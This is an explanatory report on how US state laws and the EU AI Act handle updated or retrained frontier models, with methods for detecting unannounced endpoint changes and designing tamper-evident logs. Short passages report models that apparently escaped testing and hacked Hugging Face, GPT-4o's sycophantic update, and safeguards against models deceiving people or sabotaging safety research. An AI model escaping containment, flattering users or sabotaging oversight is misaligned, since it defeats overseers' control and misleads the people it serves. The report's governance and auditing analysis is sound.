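The company that built the model underneath a hiring tool has separate duties from its customers. California, New York and the EU have special rules for the largest general-purpose models because of the damage these might do, such as helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. Under the two American laws, the main disclosure duty applies when a developer releases a model. If a developer releases a model once and then retrains it every month, what it must disclose depends largely on whether the retrained versions count as new releases.

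### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a model can become a frontier model after its release. For example, if a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 2 × 10²³ a week for reinforcement learning, the model exceeds the threshold in the 51st week.

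A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

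A system card can serve as the report if it includes all this information. Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. A large developer that published its report that late could now face a penalty of up to $1 million.

The report contains little information about how a model has changed. If the law had applied to GPT-4o, the seven basic items, except for the date, could have been identical before and after the April 2025 update that made the model more sycophantic.

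Large developers also have two duties that don't depend on a release:

| Document | When the developer must update it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Review at least once a year. Publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |

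The second of these suits a model that changes constantly, because the deadline applies whether or not anyone thinks the latest change was important. But it covers only the developer's internal use, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means?

Under SB 53, it is mostly the developer who decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The act does not define that threshold, but it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they determine it. Because they must also comply with their frameworks, a company's own definition binds it until the company changes the framework. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) points out that the act doesn't define a "material modification" of the framework either.

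A decent argument for this arrangement is that engineers know more than legislators about which changes matter, and a definition written in 2025 might already look dated. The drawback is that two companies could make the same update and only one would have to publish a report. California is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The California Department of Technology has to review the act's definitions every year, but according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it is asking for comments on only three terms: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

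Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a later version of a model as substantially modified if it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and if Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. An update that made a model much better at geometry but no more dangerous would meet only the first condition.

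Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, which may be several versions back. This is the right choice because it catches gradual changes that a comparison with the previous version would miss.

OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". OpenAI says that when it releases an updated model, or has reason to think a model's risks have changed, it may run lighter evaluations to determine whether its report needs updating. It gives more specific reasons for an update only for models subject to the EU's AI Act, so readers can only guess at the test it uses for California.

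Anthropic also has a compliance framework. When the company announced it, it urged Congress to require developers to update their system cards when models are "substantially modified", but did not suggest a definition of that term.

### Three updates under Google's test

Google's test is clear enough to try on the kinds of update that cause trouble for documentation.

A monthly fine-tune that makes replies shorter and warmer needs no new report, but one that makes the model much better at finding flaws in software probably does. The two updates may use the same method, amount of computing and schedule, so the developer can't know which kind it has made without testing for dangerous capabilities.

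A changed reward weighting is more likely to go unreported, because it often changes a model's tendencies while leaving its capabilities largely the same. GPT-4o's sycophancy was harmful, but it was not a new capability and had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. A frontier model could probably undergo the same change today without a new report. Google's test for a substantial modification starts with capabilities, although the company also considers a model's tendencies when it assesses the risks that remain after safety measures, and it may revise those assessments if monitoring reveals a problem.

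The hardest case is a model retrained every few hours. If every checkpoint counted as substantially modified, a developer working at the pace of Cursor's Composer would have to publish about 1,750 reports a year. Almost no checkpoint would count on its own, but the changes might add up to a substantial modification. Comparing each checkpoint with the last assessed version would in principle catch this, but Google makes that comparison when a round of post-training (training after the initial large run) is complete, and continuous training has no obvious end.

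If the developer instead tested once a week, about 34 checkpoints would go live between tests. If the 20th crossed the threshold, the developer would miss the deadline, because the report is due no later than release. To comply with the law, it would have to test every checkpoint for the relevant capabilities, or stop for a full assessment well before reaching the threshold.

### Has anyone enforced the rule on modified models?

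As of early December 2026, there is apparently no well-known enforcement action or prominent dispute over an update released without a new report. The public disputes have been about whether OpenAI kept its other promises.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report released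 with the model.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, so no report was missing, but a dispute over "substantially modified" would probably resemble this argument. The company that wrote the test would also be the first to interpret it, perhaps with a release date approaching. Vague wording would help the company in court, so it has little reason to be more precise.

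In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerns new models rather than changes to existing ones.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) links the subpoena to incidents involving OpenAI's models, including one at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models had escaped from testing and hacked the site. A duty that begins at release does little to address problems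 a model causes during testing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This objection is especially strong for updates, because users can't tell whether an update has made a chatbot better at designing a virus and so have no grounds for asking the developer for a missing report.

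### New York and the proposals in Congress

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as California's law does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

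Penalties under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers must also disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The more important difference for changing models is that New York will have a regulator. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules to implement the act. The office could, for example, require developers to decide whether an update is substantial by comparing it with the last version they reported on. Large developers would probably follow such a rule everywhere, since they rarely release different models in different states.

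Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress as of early December, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

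Under an approval system, the definition of a changed model would matter far more than it does in California, because a developer that wrongly treated an update as minor would have released an unapproved model. But if every update needed approval, a developer might have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault. Medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem by approving some changes in advance, and a federal regulator would probably need something like that for routine retraining.

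The history of state bills suggests that the strictest proposals will struggle to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice had passed.

### In the EU, a later version is still the same model

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, depend less on the moment of release. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the original developer does after the large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this includes fine-tuning after release, which therefore never creates a new model. Under this approach, GPT-4o and its five major updates would have counted as one model. Two products with different names could also count as one model if they came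 from the same initial training run.

The developer's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to draw up technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, keep it up to date, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also keep up-to-date information available to companies that build products on the model.

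The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the old documentation until ten years after the model's release. Because later versions count as the same model, the ten years start with the first release. If a developer released a model in 2026 and was still updating it in 2034, it could discard its record of the 2034 version after two years.

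Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing or being able to foresee that a model will have high-impact capabilities, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Under the Code, the developer also gives the AI Office a safety report on each such model.

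The developer must update that report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The second usefully adds to Google's test for California, because giving a model new tools can make it more dangerous without changing its weights. If the developer makes the change deliberately, the Code requires it to finish updating the report before the changed model goes on the market.

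The Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a change, with some exceptions. OpenAI's list of exceptions covers a model whose capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, a model that the Code considers similarly safe or safer, and a model that OpenAI plans to follow with a more capable one in less than a month. OpenAI releases new models so quickly that the last exception could apply often. The new model would need its own assessment, but the older one might stay in use for months with an outdated report.

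### When another company changes the model

Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else built. In the EU, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and published its weights. Another company would become a provider only if it used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify the model. If it used 10²³ operations a month for fine-tuning, it would take more than 16 years to reach that threshold, even if regulators added the months together. They might not, because the rule refers to the computing power used for "the modification".

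If a company doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used and can't estimate it, it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields.

A computing threshold is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from paperwork about ordinary adaptations. But it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan made a small open model give worse medical advice with modest fine-tuning, and a company could do the same to a large one with far less than a third of the original computing power. California's law seems even less likely to cover such a company, because its definition of a frontier developer refers to someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

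### Does any developer have to disclose its reward signals?

SB 53 does not mention reward signals. A developer may describe them in the transparency reports the law requires, but it can leave them out and still comply.

The EU comes closer, because Annex XI of the AI Act requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to cover the main design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The wording is almost the same as in the rules for high-risk systems and has the same weakness. The Code's standard form gives a sample answer in which the developer trained the model first to predict the next word and then on a dataset of human preferences. An answer that general could stay the same even if the developer raised the weight of user ratings from 10 to 35 per cent.

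The following table applies the rules to the three updates, assuming that the model is large enough for every rule to cover it and that the developer uses a test like Google's in California.

| Update | New public report in California | EU technical documentation | EU safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fine-tune for a warmer tone | Probably not | A short update, if the developer considers the change relevant | No update for this change alone |
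| More weight on user ratings | Probably not | Arguably an update, since the optimization target has changed | An update only if the change undermines the case that risks are acceptable |
| Retraining every few hours toward the same target | Not for a typical checkpoint | A description of the retraining, but hardly an entry for each checkpoint | An update at least every six months, if capabilities have materially changed |

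The EU's documentation duty is the only one likely to cover a change in reward weighting that doesn't affect the model's capabilities. But the public would not see the documentation, and regulators would see it only if they requested it. If a developer raised the weight of user ratings in March and lowered it again in May, a regulator who requested the current documentation in June might find no sign of either change.

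## Who would keep the record up to date, and who could check it?

Only the developer's staff know when a reward signal changes, so they would have to record each change as it happened to give a regulator a full history. They may also have the most to lose from recording those changes honestly.

### What each candidate can see

| Record keeper | What it can see | What it could gain by silence |
|---|---|---|
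| Training team | Reward signals, weights, discarded data, failed tests | Faster releases, and no written evidence of its own mistakes |
| Separate risk team in the same company | The same records, if the company grants access | Good relations with colleagues, and no delay to the products that pay its wages |
| Business that deploys or fine-tunes the model | How the model performs on its own work, and any changes it makes itself | Freedom from the duties and complaints that a recorded change can bring |
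| Outside auditor or public registry | Whatever the developer hands over, plus the results of outside tests | Repeat business, if the developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Less work, and no public admission that it missed a problem |

The training team has to write the entries, because only its members know what they changed and why. For example, Composer's broken tool calls came from a data-discarding rule that Cursor's customers could not see. Someone else should check the entries, and a risk team in the same company is best placed to do so daily.

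The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these roles and gives companies a checklist for allocating them. The Code doesn't require a log of optimization targets, but the roles would suit one. The head of training could own each change and sign its entry. A risk team could provide support and monitoring by running the tests and recording the observed effect. For assurance, internal auditors could pick entries at random and compare them with the training software's records. A board committee could provide oversight by asking about missing entries and unexplained results.

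The Code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Information and computing power matter most for a log, because a risk team that can't read the reward code or run its own tests has to rely on what the training team tells it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also protect whistleblowers, which would help an employee who knew that an entry was false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on similar arrangements, including an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk.

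A business that builds on the model may notice a fault before the developer does, but it can't see the reward signals that led to it. If the business fine-tunes the model itself, it has a reason to say little about the changes, because substantially modifying a high-risk system can make the business the system's provider under EU law.

A public registry would depend on what developers chose to send. At least 20 developers have published reports under a voluntary G7 framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but these cover a company's general approach to risk, not recent changes to a particular model. Outsiders can't fill such gaps by themselves, as the blank fields in the BlenderBot 3 report showed.

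Regulators can demand documents and punish a company for lying, but many never receive the relevant ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found rules on assessing systemic risk in 16 of the jurisdictions it covered. Fewer than a quarter of these rules required anyone to share the results with a named authority, so most assessments stay inside the company.

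### Do developers keep their documents up to date?

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined all 74,970 model repositories (folders holding a model and its files) on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or about 43 per cent, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the cards' sections and found that 74.3 per cent of cards had a section on training, 17.4 per cent on limitations and 15.4 per cent on evaluation.

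Of more than 32,000 cards, only 639 covered environmental impact, and model-building tools appeared to have written 542 of those sections automatically. That leaves about 97 written by people. The shares of cards covering training and environmental impact were rising, while the shares covering the other sections were falling. This supports leaving the routine parts of a log to software.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. Lack of time is therefore a poor reason to leave a widely used model without a card.

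*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a newer and much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90 per cent described the model's architecture, but only about 20 per cent discussed interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs. Neither study measured how often developers revise their cards, and even a complete card may be out of date. There seems to be no well-known study of revisions, though one would be fairly easy to do because Hugging Face keeps each card's edit history.

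There is better evidence on how companies' openness has changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the results, and doing so raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

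Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of this fall probably reflects a different set of companies and a harder test, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of others. But there are also signs of a real decline in transparency. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

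All 13 companies got the point for publishing a change log. Six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a customer might not be able to tell which model a log entry refers to. Only about half clearly described the stages of training and the aim of each, fewer than in earlier editions. A company can therefore get the point for a change log without disclosing new training goals.

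Checking public documents is taking less work. Six of the 13 companies had not submitted reports, so Wan and colleagues searched for their disclosures by hand and with an AI agent built on Claude 4. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, which experts had to remove. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so a registry could probably track dozens of developers' release notes with a small staff, though it still couldn't collect information the developers had never published.

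### What impact statements and filings can teach

Governments have long asked organisations to document the harm they might do, with mixed results. Under a 1970 law, US agencies must write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Mehta and colleagues describe how agencies assessed effects piecemeal, which made it hard to take a wider view, and how the statements became justifications for projects instead of a way to hold anyone accountable for them. A log of AI updates could fail in the same ways if the team wrote each entry after deciding to release and nobody reviewed the entries together.

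The law made agencies' decisions more open by requiring agencies to respond to every public comment. A 1977 statement on storing oil in a Texas salt dome needed only 15 pages for the comments and replies, but a project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to answer about 50,000 comments a week if one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had commented each week. A developer could group similar comments and reply to each group, as long as an outsider could check that the grouping hadn't hidden the awkward ones.

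Canada uses a questionnaire for automated decision systems. Mehta and colleagues looked at one completed for a tool that assesses employee reviews. Questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" allowed only a yes or no. The questionnaire asked only for the general type of training data, and whether the designers had a documented process for handling unexpected effects. The same answers could remain correct no matter how many times the designers changed what the tool optimises for.

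Under China's filing system, companies must give short written answers about their algorithms, including the risks and how the company prevents them. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment found that the public part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, was so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. The confidential part may be better, but readers can't tell. Any system that gives the public a summary and keeps the details private has this problem.

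### How can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

Outsiders can send a model the same prompts over time and compare the answers, as researchers did with GPT-4 in 2023. Newer methods limit the risk of false alarms, and some are cheap enough to run every hour. They test an endpoint, an address where other software can access a company's model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers. Suppose an auditor collects ten answers to a prompt in March and ten more in June. The auditor takes the answers two at a time and calculates the share of positions at which both have the same token. In this invented case, two March answers match at 24 per cent of positions on average, two June answers also match at 24 per cent, and a March answer matches a June answer at 18 per cent. The distance between the two sets is:

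D = 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12

If the model hadn't changed, the three percentages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To check whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the 20 answers, splits them into two new groups of ten, recalculates D, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, the auditor can report a change with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. A real audit combines the results from many prompts.

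In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a 5 per cent risk of false alarms, the method had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting an altered model. The alterations included quantisation, in which a company stores the weights less precisely to save money. It is hard for a developer to change a model's behaviour on one task without detectably changing it on others, and the method detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

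Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, comparing each with the weights Meta had published. They flagged 11, whereas a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints all passed. The researchers say they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

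Even an inexpensive audit becomes expensive when repeated every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by using token probabilities, which some services return along with the text. The researchers send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages. If a token's average probability stays near 62 per cent for weeks and then settles at 55, something has changed. On small open models, the method could detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

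The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year on a model that never changed, so they counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked.

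Of the 37, 34 affected models with published weights. Publishing the weights doesn't protect customers from changes to a copy they use on another company's servers. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many model providers, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the rest, which uses prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two tokens. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, is set to its minimum. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but a nearly tied prompt can produce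 either of the two. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always produces the same token.

The researchers took 50 samples per prompt as a reference and then three a day. So few samples can differ from the reference by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25 per cent. The researchers used five prompts for nearly every endpoint, and the chance of this happening with all five on the same day is about one in a thousand. They also required the difference to last at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. One clearly matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected an old Mistral model's name to a different, larger model.

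| Method | What the service must provide | Cost of hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers | Ordinary text | About $146 |
| Tracking token probabilities | Probabilities for the likeliest tokens | About $0.14 |
| Repeating nearly tied prompts | The first token of the response | About $2.20 |

Hourly checks with nearly tied prompts would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint for the cheaper models in the live study. At these prices, a consumer group could afford to monitor every major endpoint.

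An alarm doesn't show why a model changed. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a harmless difference in how the company Chutes converted tokens into text. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users would have set off the same kind of alarm. For a model like Composer, which Cursor may replace several times a day, alarms alone would be useless. An auditor would have to compare the dates of the alarms with the developer's log and ask the developer about any change missing from it.

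A test that detects no change doesn't prove a company is honest either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test would not certify a reseller, because it covers only the prompts the auditor used. A company could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model, though it would risk a scandal if caught. Ordinary commercial rules can also block some tests. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which prevented one-token tests there but not on OpenAI's own service.

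In principle, a company could attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that shows which model produced it. In one method from 2022, the proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image classifier. Newer methods are faster, but they still need the company's cooperation.

### Would a detailed log give too much away?

Developers can reasonably object that a log of reward signals would help competitors, who could learn from months of expensive experiments by reading which weights a company had tried and abandoned. Wan and colleagues think that fear of competition and copyright lawsuits explains some of the secrecy about data and computing power, and that reporting risks could expose companies to liability. If a developer recorded that ratings reward flattery, someone suing over flattery could use that entry. This is a good argument for a legal duty to keep the log, because developers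 would probably leave the most important warnings out of a voluntary one.

Secrecy is partly a choice, though. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM is an imperfect counterexample, because it sells mainly to businesses, which may want more documentation than consumers do. It also put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so a competitor would gain much less by copying it than by copying the latest GPT. DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample, because it described the rewards used to train R1, a model that competed with the leaders.

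Publishing a target could also help people game it. The risk is greatest for recommender systems, because spammers who know that replies count for far more than likes will write posts that provoke replies. Chatbot users have less to gain from knowing how heavily ratings count, although an organised group could try to shift the political slant of a model's answers by rating them. Publishing exact thresholds for safety filters would help attackers. But companies can disclose a lot without helping people game or attack their systems. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their model weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

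Tiered access would answer much of both objections by giving each reader a different amount of detail:

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | Date, kind of signal, direction of the change, reason, expected effect and later result |
| Business customers | The same, plus affected versions and relevant test results, with advance notice |
| Auditor | The full log, including exact weights, discarding rules, objections and a sample of scored examples |
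| Regulator | The auditor's report, and the full log on request |

If a developer raised the weight of user ratings from 10 to 35 per cent, the public entry might read, "User ratings now have much more influence, because people found replies curt. This may make the model too agreeable." A journalist would then know what to test for, and a competitor would learn little. The auditor would see both weights and could confirm that "much more" was a fair description. Without that check, public summaries could easily become as vague as the Weibo filing. It would be better if a regulator, not the developer, chose the auditor.

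Keeping a record need not be a heavy burden for small companies. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google or OpenAI, came second and third in the index. A company that fine-tunes a model once a month and spends 40 minutes on each entry would spend eight hours a year writing them. Testing the effects of each change would take longer, and one company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. A fair rule would let a small business refer to the original developer's log for the underlying model and record only its own changes.

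### How could a log reveal later edits?

Another objection is that staff may write the log to justify decisions they have already made, as the history of impact statements suggests. Recording the expected effect of an update before release makes this harder, but only if nobody can quietly rewrite it once the results are in.

A tamper-evident log makes such rewriting visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct another text with the same one. The software calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text together with the previous fingerprint:

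hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Every day the developer publishes the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the log's text. Suppose that in May someone changes the expected rate of flattery in the 3 March entry from 11 to 20 per cent, so that the actual result looks less surprising. The edit changes the fingerprint for 3 March and every one after it. When an auditor recalculates the fingerprints from the full log, they do not match the ones the developer published in March and April. Web browsers already rely on public logs built on a similar principle to expose wrongly issued security certificates.

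A competitor could guess the contents of a short entry from its fingerprint. If the entry contained only a date and a weight, for example, the competitor could calculate the fingerprint for every possible weight and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this. The developer shares the number with the auditor but not the public.

The method can't stop a developer from writing a false entry or leaving one out. Internal auditors can look for false entries by comparing the log with the reward code and a sample of scored examples. Outside tests can help find missing entries. If a consumer group's monitoring shows that a model changed on 12 April and the log has no entry for that date, the developer can't insert one later without breaking the chain of published fingerprints.
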